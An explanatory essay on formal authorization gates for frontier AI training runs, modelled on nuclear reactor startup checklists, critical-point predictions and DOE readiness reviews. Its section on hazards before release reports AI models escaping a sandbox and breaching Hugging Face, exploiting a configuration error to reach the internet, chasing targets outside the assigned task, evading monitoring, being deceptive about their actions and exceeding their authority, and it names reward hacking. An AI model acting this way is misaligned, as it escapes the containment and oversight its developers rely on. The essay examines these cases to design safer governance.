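# Formal authorization gates for launching large AI training runs

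## What a large training run is, and what a launch gate decides

To train a large AI model, a company must commit a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips to one job for weeks or months. An authorization gate is a formal rule that a training run may not start, or continue, until named people have reviewed specified evidence and approved the run. The rule is modeled on nuclear power, where operators start a reactor only after they have completed checklists, calculated how the reactor will behave and received explicit permission. AI developers have mostly made their formal safety decisions later, when they release a finished model to customers. That began to shift in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each held back training runs on safety grounds.

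### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of current capability. It is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic that runs on a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an illustrative model with a trillion weights. Training is the search for good values for the weights. Anyone who has the file of trained weights has the model, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

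The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Software measures the prediction's error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The model picks up its general abilities during this stage. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training in following instructions.

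Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many of these tasks need tools, so the model may write and run code, search files or call other programs. This is a large change for safety because computers now execute the model's commands, whereas in pretraining it only predicted existing text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and on its staff's use of frontier models because both can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. A characteristic failure of RL is reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what the task's designers wanted.

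Throughout both stages, the training software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. Hardware in a large cluster fails often, and with a recent checkpoint engineers lose hours of work instead of weeks. Evaluators can also test a checkpoint while the run continues. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data. Developers can start several different RL runs from one checkpoint of a base model. Halting a run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, but it delays training and leaves chips idle.

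Before the main run, developers usually make smaller precursor runs using the same method. The large run is too expensive to repeat, so they need to find errors in the method while those errors cost less to fix. Precursor runs can also test safety. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to assess how the model behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

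### Counting compute

Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications of the kind the chips perform. The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of running time

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips deliver. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. For example, a hypothetical run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP a second, at 40% utilization for 90 days.

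- The cluster's peak rate is 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP a second.
- At 40% utilization it delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
- The total is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The chip count in the example is realistic. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, in its largest training run to date. Utilization is the least certain number. At 30% the total drops to 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.9 × 10^26. The peak rate also depends on the number format, because many chips run faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Two engineers can honestly report different totals for the same run unless they agree on the format.

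A run's operations can also be counted from the model's design instead of the hardware. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight for every fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. In designs that use only some of their weights at a time, only the active ones count. A trillion-weight model that used all its weights would reach the example's 3 × 10^26 FLOP after roughly 50 trillion fragments. Having both figures helps at a launch gate because the company can calculate the design figure before the run and compare it with the hardware figure as the run goes on. If the two differ, either the estimate was poor or somebody has changed the plan.

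Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run in late 2026 was to last at least six weeks. In six weeks, the example cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half of the example run, although a company would presumably use the chips for other work. Safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it). If an RL run spent 10^26 FLOP generating the model's attempts, monitoring them at that rate would take the example cluster just under six days.

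### The several starts of one run

A frontier model goes through several launches, and a company could put a gate at any of them.

Pretraining is the obvious place for a launch gate, since that is when the company commits the most money and when the new weights first come into existence. Anthropic's 2026 delay came at this point. The move to RL is another place for one. Evaluators can examine the base model by then, but it is about to receive tools and rewards, which bring different kinds of hazards. OpenAI held back a large RL run at this point in August.

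A scale-up is less clear-cut. A team may start with a modest run and, if it likes the results, extend it with more chips or more time, without anyone deciding at a single moment to launch something large. Buhl and colleagues include a possible remedy in their sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. They allow a buffer for further training, measured against a tenth of the pretraining compute, and set a definite point for review by calling for a new safety case once the developer has used up the buffer. In the invented run, a tenth is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or nine days on the same cluster.

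When people decide whether to restart a paused run, they usually know something they did not know at the first launch, even though the model and chips are the same. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company restarted 11 days later, on October 1, after using AI agents to attack its own containment and repairing the weaknesses they found. A gate that applied only to new runs would not have covered that restart.

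These four are not a complete list. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs." A gate that applies only to large runs will miss improvements made without them, however carefully the company operates it.

### Launching is a different decision from releasing

For a release decision, evaluators can question the model, attack it and measure what it can do before anyone chooses who may use it. When a company launches pretraining, the model does not exist yet, so the people approving the run have to judge a forecast, a plan and the condition of the facility. They can inspect the cluster's security directly, but they can only estimate what the model will be able to do.

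Most existing policy covers the release of models. Buhl and colleagues separate development (designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards) from deployment. They say safety cases could inform a decision to begin a training run, but their main example is deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for assessing severe risks under California and EU law to externally deployed models, and only in some cases to models in internal use.

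OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, goes further. It restricts deployment at the "High" capability level, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. That requirement applies to training, but it takes effect when a model under development reaches the threshold. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity only after it had a version of the model to evaluate. Such a threshold could apply from the first day of pretraining only if someone predicted that the run would cross it.

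A company can also decide differently about release and further training for the same model family. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company still hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. A few weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra while it was preparing the existing version for release.

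In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described development as three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances to the next. All the training happens in the research stage, so the first of these reviews comes after the large runs. A launch gate would have to come earlier, within that stage. The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law should require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release.

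### Hazards before release

A separate launch gate is needed only if something serious can go wrong while the model is still in the data center. Otherwise, a careful release decision would be enough.

The first hazard is theft. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Every checkpoint is another copy to protect, and an early one may be less safe than the finished product because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed pretraining primarily to improve the security of the weights and the quality of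 the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Security suits a launch gate particularly well because protecting the weights after they have leaked is useless.

A model in training may also act outside its environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during testing, but RL training uses similar environments, and in the September incident a configuration error was enough to open a path to the internet. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its containment, they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and move between systems. OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors,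 which is some reassurance, though OpenAI was testing its own defenses.

It is hard to know in advance how likely a given model is to try such things. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive about its own actions and more prone to exceed its authority. One model's good record is therefore weak evidence about its successor, which is a problem for anyone who must approve a run before the successor exists.

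The remaining hazard is use inside the company. Employees may give a new model access to code, accounts and internal tools months before the public sees it. OpenAI found misaligned actions in sessions where its staff had a model work for long periods, and responded with a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of those cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal deployment. Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, so a fault in one model used internally could affect the next.

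These hazards vary by stage of training. During pretraining the model takes no actions, and theft is the main concern. The risk of unauthorized action begins with RL and internal use. This suggests different checks at different points. It also weakens the argument for requiring evidence about a model's behavior before pretraining, when there is no behavior to examine.

### Three questions, and why reactors

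Whether a gate restrains anyone depends on who signs, what they must check first, and whether the conditions of approval still apply during the run. The last is easy to neglect, but a model can change a great deal during a 90-day run, and a company using a hundred thousand chips has strong reasons to let the run finish.

Reactors are a useful comparison because their operators have had to settle these questions in practice. Starting a reactor is a distinct act with a known hazard, and people must approve it based on a prediction, before they can observe the result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier RL run, and names aviation and nuclear power as the standard of rigor to aim for. It also concedes that AI will be harder, because new complexity emerges at each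 level of capability. The two fields differ most in prediction. Reactor operators can calculate the control-rod position at which the chain reaction will sustain itself, then check the calculation against the real reactor. No one can yet make a comparable calculation of whether a model will try to leave its sandbox.

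## How a reactor is started: checklist, predicted critical point and permission

Reactor operators can predict a startup because a chain reaction follows simple arithmetic. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases two or three new neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Idaho, calls a reactor subcritical when k is below 1 and the reaction dies away, critical when k is exactly 1 and the reaction sustains itself, and supercritical when k is above 1 and the reaction grows. "Critical" therefore describes any reactor running normally at steady power.

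To start a reactor, operators raise k from below 1 to slightly above it, let the power climb, and bring k back to 1 at the level they want. They raise k mainly by pulling neutron-absorbing control rods out of the core. In many reactors they can also dilute boron, another absorber, in the cooling water.

### Why operators approach criticality slowly

Groh (1997), in *Reactor Physics (Mostly) Associated with Start Up*, a training text for Canadian plant staff, called startup a reactor's most vulnerable state. The reason lies in a small minority of neutrons. Bernard, in *Subcritical Multiplication and Reactor Startup*, a lecture from MIT's reactor laboratory, gave figures for a typical reactor. A prompt neutron, released directly by a fission, lives for about a ten-thousandth of a second. About 0.65% of neutrons are delayed, emerging later from the decay of fission fragments, and live 12.2 seconds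 on average. They raise the average lifetime across all neutrons to 0.079 seconds.

As long as k exceeds 1 by much less than 0.0065, the reactor needs its delayed neutrons to keep the reaction going, and the power rises over seconds or minutes. Once the excess passes 0.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt critical. In Bernard's example, a reactor whose power grew on the timescale of the prompt neutrons would increase its power by a factor of about 22,000 in one millisecond, too fast for any operator to react.

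A reactor at low power also lacks a natural brake. At higher power, a rise in output heats the fuel and water, which in most designs lowers k and slows the rise. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993) notes that this feedback has no effect until the reactor produces enough heat to change its own temperature. Until then, safety depends on the operators and automatic shutdown systems.

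Operators cannot measure k directly, so their procedures limit how fast the power may rise. The usual measure is the startup rate, the number of factors of ten by which power grows in a minute, in decades per minute. It is related to the reactor period, the time in seconds that power takes to grow by a factor of 2.718:

startup rate = 26.06 / period

In one of the handbook's examples, k is 1.0025, the period is 18.1 seconds and the startup rate is 1.44 decades per minute, so power would grow about 27-fold in a minute. American pressurized-water plants commonly limit the rate to around one decade per minute.

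### Checks, watch and permission

Most of the work of starting a reactor comes before any control rod moves. The *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes an exercise in which trainees put the stages of a startup from cold shutdown in order. Before they take the reactor critical, operators start the coolant pumps, make the emergency systems ready for use and bring the coolant to its normal zero-load temperature. The main feedwater pump and the generator come afterward.

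The checklist also covers the nuclear instruments. After a long shutdown, or with fresh fuel, a core may contain too few neutrons for its detectors to register. Operators could then draw the rods past the critical point without noticing, and the power might be rising uncontrollably by the time a reading appeared. Plants therefore install a neutron source, a small piece of material that emits neutrons steadily. Bernard's rule is that the instruments must be on scale before a startup begins. The team must also know the shutdown margin, the amount by which the rods could hold the reactor subcritical even if the most effective rod stuck fully out. The Department of Energy handbook gives a typical requirement of 1% to 5% in reactivity, the measure of how far k is from 1.

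Little beyond the outline of the reactor watch on US naval vessels is public. The U.S. Navy's *Electronics Technician, Nuclear Power (ETN)* (2026), a set of occupational standards, lists reactor control operator and reactor control supervisor as separate jobs on submarines. The engineering officer of the watch directs them. Under the U.S. Navy's *BUPERSINST 1540.41*, a personnel instruction, every nuclear-trained officer on a submarine except the captain, the executive officer and the engineer must qualify for that post and stay proficient in it. In Lonquist's *How to startup a nuclear reactor*, a newsletter piece, a former submariner recalled overlapping procedures and several teams working under one leader. The enlisted reactor operator began by raising the rods a few inches by remote control.

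According to former crew members, the engineering officer of the watch customarily asks the commanding officer for permission to start the reactor. Once the commanding officer grants it, the engineering officer gives the order to the reactor operator, who repeats it back and begins to move the rods. Neither the operator nor the engineering officer can decide to start the reactor, and each startup needs its own permission.

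The Navy does not publish its reactor manuals, its startup checklists, its numerical limits on startup rate or the tolerance it allows on a predicted critical point. Its public documents also leave unclear how far a captain may delegate permission for a startup in port. The government released the Atomic Energy Commission's *Naval Reactors Physics Handbook, Volume 2* (1959) only in April 2022, in response to a request from the Federation of American Scientists. This secrecy matters little for the physics, because naval reactors obey the same equations as civilian ones. The account below comes from open handbooks and civilian records, and the Navy's own rules may be stricter.

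### The estimated critical position

Before each startup, operators calculate the estimated critical position, which is how far they will have to withdraw the rods to reach criticality. The calculation balances reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, which is zero at criticality and negative below it. Operators often measure reactivity in hundred-thousandths (pcm). They add up the negative reactivity from everything that holds the core below criticality, and withdrawing the rods must add an equal amount of positive reactivity.

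Four terms usually matter, according to the Department of Energy handbook:

- The core's own reactivity at normal temperature with no xenon in it. This changes as the fuel burns.
- The xenon that was in the core at shutdown and has not yet decayed.
- The xenon that has formed since shutdown.
- The difference between the present temperature and the normal one.

Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it comes from the decay of another fission product, iodine-135. While the reactor runs, neutrons destroy much of the xenon as it forms. After a shutdown, the iodine keeps decaying but only its own decay removes the xenon, so the amount of xenon climbs for several hours before it falls. The predicted critical point therefore depends on the time since shutdown and the power at which the reactor was running beforehand.

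Here is an invented balance for a reactor some hours after shutdown.

| Term | Reactivity (pcm) |
|---|---|
| Core with all rods in, no xenon, normal temperature | −3,000 |
| Xenon left over from before shutdown | −500 |
| Xenon formed since shutdown | −1,500 |
| Coolant slightly below normal temperature | +200 |
| Total | −4,800 |

The rods must add 4,800 pcm of reactivity. The operator uses a rod worth curve, which shows how much reactivity the rods have added at each height, to find the position that adds this amount. If the rods could add only 4,500 pcm when fully withdrawn, no position would make the reactor critical, and the handbook instructs operators not to attempt the startup.

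Temperature has a positive sign in the table because in most designs cooler water raises k. This effect can be significant even when no rods move. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-39* (1992) describes a plant where operators were shutting the reactor down during a shift change while the steam systems kept removing heat. The cooling overcame the effect of the control rods, and the reactor returned to criticality. The operators noticed in about two minutes and made it subcritical again.

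Since the inputs are uncertain, the prediction comes with a band. At the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 1985, the band was 50 steps of rod travel (about five-eighths of an inch each) either side of the predicted position. If the reactor went critical outside the band, staff had to investigate the cause. The normal response is to put the rods back in, find the error and recalculate before another attempt. According to the handbook, a large gap between the estimated and actual positions would mean that the core was not behaving as designed. The fault might be in the calculation or in the reactor, and operators can't tell which by continuing the startup.

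Operators can also withdraw control rods more cautiously when they expect a poor estimate of the critical point. In bulletin 79-12, the NRC asked operators of boiling-water reactors to withdraw rods one notch at a time, starting well before the predicted position, whenever unusual conditions such as high xenon made the estimate doubtful. According to a 1977 NRC circular, peak xenon at the Monticello plant had forced operators to withdraw far more rods than usual and had pushed the reaction toward the top of the core, so one notch of one rod added much more reactivity than it should have. After a similar event at Dresden Unit 2 in 1972, the staff had used notch-by-notch withdrawal for the next startup but had not made it a standing practice.

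### Watching the approach: the 1/M plot

Operators have a second way to find the critical point, which uses live readings instead of the reactor's history. A subcritical reactor with a neutron source settles at a steady neutron level, because each source neutron starts a short family of fissions before the chain dies out. With source strength S, the level is

N = S / (1 − k)

The factor 1/(1 − k) is the subcritical multiplication, M. With k at 0.6, a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation sustains a population of 250. M grows without limit as k approaches 1, so it is easier to plot its inverse, 1/M, which falls to zero at criticality. Operators seldom know the strength of the source, so they divide the starting count rate by the current one. The source strength cancels, and the ratio still reaches zero when k reaches 1.

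The following counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rod height (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 133 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 400 | 0.25 |

1/M falls by 0.25 every 10 inches. A straight line through the points reaches zero at 40 inches, where the reactor should go critical. Each doubling of the count rate halves the remaining distance to criticality, so the operators should see about 800 counts per second at 35 inches.

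Operators withdraw the rods in steps and pause after each one to let the neutron level settle. This typically takes one to two minutes, according to the Department of Energy handbook, and longer as k nears 1. If an operator recorded the count while it was still rising, the value of 1/M would be too high and the line would reach zero too far out. The operator would then expect criticality later than it would actually occur.

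Real plots curve, which Bernard attributes to instrument noise and the placement of the source and detectors. If the source and a detector are together at the center of the core, the detector registers source neutrons and almost none of the multiplication in the fuel, so the plot stays nearly flat as the reactor approaches criticality. The correct arrangement puts the source in the middle, surrounded by fuel, with the detectors outside the fuel. Rods are also less effective near the ends of their travel than in the middle, so equal movements do not add equal reactivity.

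In the handbook's worked example, counts start at 50 and rise to 55 after 2 inches of withdrawal, 67 after 4 inches and eventually 500 after 12 inches. A line through the first two points alone would put criticality at 22 inches. With the 4-inch reading, the estimate falls to about 13 inches and stays there for the rest of the withdrawal. The early estimate was too high, which is the dangerous direction, and only continued measurement in small steps corrected it.

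### A premature start at the Summer plant

On February 28, 1985, the Summer reactor went critical 128 steps before its predicted position, and nobody in the control room noticed. The most detailed account is in *Abnormal Occurrence Report to Congress for First Quarter CY 1985* (Denton, 1985), a draft that the NRC's director of reactor regulation reviewed.

The staff had started the reactor at 6:30 that morning, kept it critical for about three hours and shut it down. They prepared a second startup for 1:30 in the afternoon. Their reactivity balance used figures for xenon and samarium (another absorber) from the brief morning run, when they should have used the reactor's longer history at power. They also used the rod-worth curve for the middle of the fuel's life, although the core was closer to the beginning. Together these choices overstated how much reactivity the rods had to supply. The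 calculation predicted that the reactor would become critical with the last bank of rods at 168 steps, but the true critical position was 40 steps.

The shift supervisor told a trainee to withdraw the bank to 100 steps, which was cautious on paper because the lower edge of the band was at 118. The trainee had never withdrawn rods at the plant or on its simulator, and nobody had told the trainee to expect criticality at any moment or to watch the instruments for it. The supervisor did not watch them closely either. Of the two other licensed operators present, one was busy at another part of the control board. The other had a good general view of the room, but the supervisor and the trainee blocked the second operator's view of those instruments.

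The reactor reached criticality at 40 steps, and the trainee kept withdrawing the control rods. Investigators later estimated that the startup rate had approached 16 to 17 decades per minute, a tenfold rise in power in less than four seconds. At 76 steps and about 6% power, an automatic system shut the reactor down. That system responds when power rises by roughly 5% of full power within two seconds, and it does not use the predicted position.

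The physical consequences were minimal. If the automatic shutdown had failed, fuel heating would have limited the power to a peak of about 32%, or about 43% if the trainee had continued to 100 steps. Denton's office pointed out that the plant's safety analysis already covered a worse case, but agreed that the event belonged in the report to Congress, mainly because staff had made significant errors. The draft listed three barriers against a rapid power rise (the people, the procedures and the automatic shutdown) and concluded that the first two had failed.

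The NRC found two violations. The supervisor had failed to monitor the instruments and to anticipate criticality whenever rods were moving, and the plant's procedures could not produce a reasonable estimate of the critical point for a reactor that had been running on and off. The company counseled the supervisor, rewrote the estimate procedure and relabeled its rod curves. The NRC's *Premature Criticality During Startup* (1985), the agency's first notice of the event, reports that the reactor was back in service the next day.

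The wrong prediction may have done more harm than having no prediction, because it gave the supervisor reason to think the first 100 steps were safe and to relax. The station's rule was meant to prevent this by requiring operators to anticipate criticality whenever they were withdrawing rods, whatever the estimate. An estimate is useful for checking what the instruments show, but it is dangerous to rely on it instead of reading them.

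Summer was not an isolated case. In September 1984, NRC inspectors had cited another plant for inadequate guidance on both the estimated critical condition and the 1/M plot. In May 1985, less than three months after the Summer event, NRC inspectors looked into a prediction error at a reactor that had gone critical with its rods below the permitted limit. In 1996, the Supply System, which ran the WNP-2 plant in Washington State, was responding to the NRC about a miscalculated critical position. These are a few cases among a great many startups, and the records don't give an error rate. But they show that trained staff sometimes miscalculate the critical point even though the physics is well understood, and that a startup procedure has to allow for such errors.

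### What a training gate would have to copy

A reactor startup has four features that an authorization gate for a training run would need. Each is simple to state but has conditions that are easy to leave out when copying it.

The team calculates and writes down the critical position before anyone moves the control rods. For a training run, the counterpart is a forecast, made before launch, of how the model will develop as training uses more computing power. The Summer staff put the wrong data into a sound method, so the inputs must be written down along with the result for a second person to check.

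Before they see the result, staff must set a band of error they will tolerate, or they will be tempted to explain away whatever they get. The band needs both an upper and a lower limit. At Summer, the danger was that the reactor went critical too early. In training, the equivalent would be a model that gained abilities sooner than forecast, which a team under commercial pressure might welcome.

If criticality falls outside the predicted band, operators put the rods back in by default, and anyone who wants to continue has to explain the discrepancy first. Restarts need the same treatment. In October 1990 an operator at Quad Cities Unit 2 in Illinois withdrew rods to raise the reactor's pressure without realizing that the procedure for reaching criticality applied again, and the reactor shut down automatically, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-04* (1991). Stopping a reactor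 usually means a delay of hours, but stopping a cluster of a hundred thousand chips is expensive, so a developer would have to settle the rule before launch, when nobody yet has a run to defend.

**One person grants permission.** On a naval vessel, the commanding officer gives permission and someone else moves the rods. At Summer, the shift supervisor set the target, gave the order and was responsible for watching the result. For a training run, the team that wants the model would ask a named person outside the team, who would approve or refuse that one run.

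## Readiness reviews before a first start, and SUBSAFE certification

The startup routine that ends with a captain's permission is meant for a reactor that has run before. The operators have started that reactor many times and calculate the estimated critical position from measurements of its core. A new reactor's designers have calculated how it will behave, but nobody has checked those calculations against the reactor itself, and the crew has never operated it. A reactor that has stood idle for years has a similar problem, because staff leave, valves seize and the written procedures no longer match the equipment. Both cases call for a readiness review, an independent check that equipment, procedures and people are fit to begin a hazardous operation.

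A frontier training run is more like a first start than a routine one. A developer makes only a few such runs, and each differs by design from the last in size, data or method. When OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run to date, nobody at the company had experience with a run that size. But the cluster, the security staff and much of the software may carry over from one run to the next, so some of the evidence could too.

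### How the Department of Energy clears a first start

Contractors operate most of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) nuclear sites. Since August 2026, they have worked under DOE Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026). It covers Hazard Category 1 facilities, where an accident could seriously harm people outside the site, and Category 2 facilities, where the serious harm would stay within it.

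The process begins when the contractor submits a notification of intent and a review plan, which DOE expects at least 90 days before the review. The plan sets the boundaries of the review, lists the equipment and safety programs it covers, and proposes the drills, interviews and demonstrations that reviewers will watch. It also lists prerequisites, which DOE defines as specific, measurable actions or conditions. The contractor must complete these before the review starts or have approved temporary substitutes, called compensatory measures, in place.

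One official, the startup approval authority, decides whether the facility may start, and that official's rank depends on the kind of start. For a reactor's first start, it is the Secretary of Energy or a delegate. If a DOE manager shut a facility down for safety reasons, the DOE official who approves its safety analysis must approve the restart. On a DOE site, a senior contractor official can approve a restart after a long shutdown or a major modification. If a contractor official is the approval authority, the contractor's own team does the review; otherwise, a DOE team does it.

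A DOE review normally takes three weeks, one for documents, one on site and one for the report. Team leaders may not assess a facility they are directly responsible for. In the report, the team must state whether DOE and the contractor have agreed on binding safety requirements, whether the contractor has put them into practice, and whether it believes workers, the public and the environment will have adequate protection. Members who disagree can add a minority opinion.

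The team works through 14 core requirements. Some concern documents, such as an approved safety analysis and up-to-date procedures. Others concern staff, whom reviewers assess through examination results, interviews and watching them work. Fire protection, emergency drills, radiation protection, criticality safety and quality assurance each have their own entry. The contractor also needs a startup plan for testing equipment, procedures and operators in stages after the start. The last two requirements apply to DOE itself, and reviewers must judge whether its overseers are qualified and whether its oversight works. A company setting up a training gate could easily forget to assess its own overseers.

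The contractor may match the depth of its review plan to the complexity of the start and the maturity of its safety programs, but it must explain in writing why it leaves out any core requirement. In an older edition of its review standard, DOE tied the depth to the circumstances of the shutdown, the size of the hazard and the complexity of the planned operation. The contractor may also split a review into segments, with separate reviews for receiving fuel, storing it and loading it before the first start. An AI developer could similarly review the cluster's security before pretraining and the model's access to tools before reinforcement learning.

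When reviewers find that the contractor has not met a requirement, they classify the finding by when the contractor must fix it:

- A prestart finding is a deficiency that would make operations unsafe from the first day. The contractor must fix it before the start.
- A post-start finding concerns a longer-term problem or the gradual decline of a program. The facility may start with the problem unsolved if the contractor has an approved plan to correct it.

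For example, operators failing a shutdown drill would presumably be a prestart finding, while a weak schedule for next year's refresher courses could wait. The split lets reviewers record every fault they see without each one blocking the start. It also gives a contractor in a hurry a strong incentive to argue that a finding can wait until after the start.

A routine restart needs no readiness review if the interruption was short, as with ordinary maintenance, and the staff use approved procedures that give specific directions for normal operation. They follow the standard startup procedures, much as the submarine crew does.

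### What changed from the 2024 order

The 2026 order replaced DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024). DOE raised the level of approval for a reactor's first start and relaxed most of the other rules.

| | 2024 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories covered | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Reviews before a first start | One by the contractor, then one by DOE | One by DOE |
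| Approval of a reactor's first start | Head of the responsible DOE program office | Secretary of Energy or a delegate |
| Idle time that triggers a review | 12 months, or up to 18 with special approval | 24 months |
| Approval of a restart after that time | Head of the program office or, below Category 1, a delegate | A senior contractor official, on DOE sites |
| Modifications that trigger a review | "Substantial" ones, which the contractor identifies with the help of six criteria | "Major" ones, under a separate design standard |
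| DOE team members reviewing their own work | Forbidden | Discouraged as far as possible |

Under DOE (2003), a Category 1 facility needed a full review after six months idle. Now, even after more than two years idle, a contractor can review such a facility with its own staff and approve the restart itself, although a DOE safety official must still agree to the review plan. Most of these changes first appeared a year earlier in DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), an order that applies only to its Office of Nuclear Energy.

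DOE's 2026 order also dropped a useful rule about restarts. Under the 2024 order, if a DOE manager had closed a facility for safety reasons, an official of comparable rank had to approve reopening it. The 2026 order assigns that decision to the safety official or a delegate, so a junior official could reopen a facility that a superior had closed.

The new definition of a shutdown is more interesting than the longer deadline. A facility does not count as shut down if its safety equipment still works, its staff have kept up their training, its procedures are current, its safety controls are in force, and someone is tracking and managing any gaps. Read literally, a contractor that met these conditions could stop work for three years and restart without the long-shutdown review. The definition is sensible, because idle time matters only through its effects on equipment and people, but it is easier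 to abuse than a fixed time limit.

### Hold points for new test reactors

In 2025, an executive order directed DOE to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of bringing all three to criticality by July 4, 2026. DOE's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a standard for projects under its Office of Nuclear Energy, sets out a faster route. The contractor first agrees with DOE on the requirements, then submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete and a final one that describes the reactor as built. DOE's reviewers aim to approve each document or send significant comments within 45 days. If the contractor changes the design in a way that affects commitments in the approved preliminary analysis, DOE must approve the change.

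The contractor may not add significant amounts of nuclear material until it has passed a single readiness review and the Secretary, or a delegate, has approved the start. Before full operation, the contractor must first complete a series of tests, beginning with the least hazardous. A Joint Test Group, with members from operations, engineering, nuclear safety and DOE, directs the tests and checks at each stage whether the plant behaves as the safety analysis predicted. The contractor proposes hold points, which are planned stops where work may continue only with approval, and DOE decides where they go and who must approve continuing past each one. After the last test, the contractor may operate within the approved analysis without further approval.

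The Groves test reactor in Texas followed this route. In July 2026 its builder, Oklo, announced that DOE had authorized it to load fuel and proceed toward criticality, just over ten months after groundbreaking. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*, the reactor first went critical in August, and in November Oklo said DOE had cleared the final hold point. DOE therefore gave permission to begin months before it gave permission to operate freely. A developer could likewise approve the first part of a run and withhold approval for the rest until its staff had compared early results with the forecast.

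DOE met its deadline. DOE's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026) reported that the Aalo-X reactor had gone critical at zero power, meaning with almost no heat output. Like a precursor run, a zero-power start tests the physics while the hazard is still small. These starts show that a formal review doesn't have to take years, but a handful of starts at low power can't show whether the shorter process is as safe as the longer one.

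Few reactors fall under these rules. They do not apply to plants that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, such as Summer. Federal law gives the director of the naval propulsion program authority over naval reactors, and the order lets the director apply its requirements to naval work "as deemed appropriate." The public can't see how much of the process the director has adopted.

### SUBSAFE: from Thresher to certification

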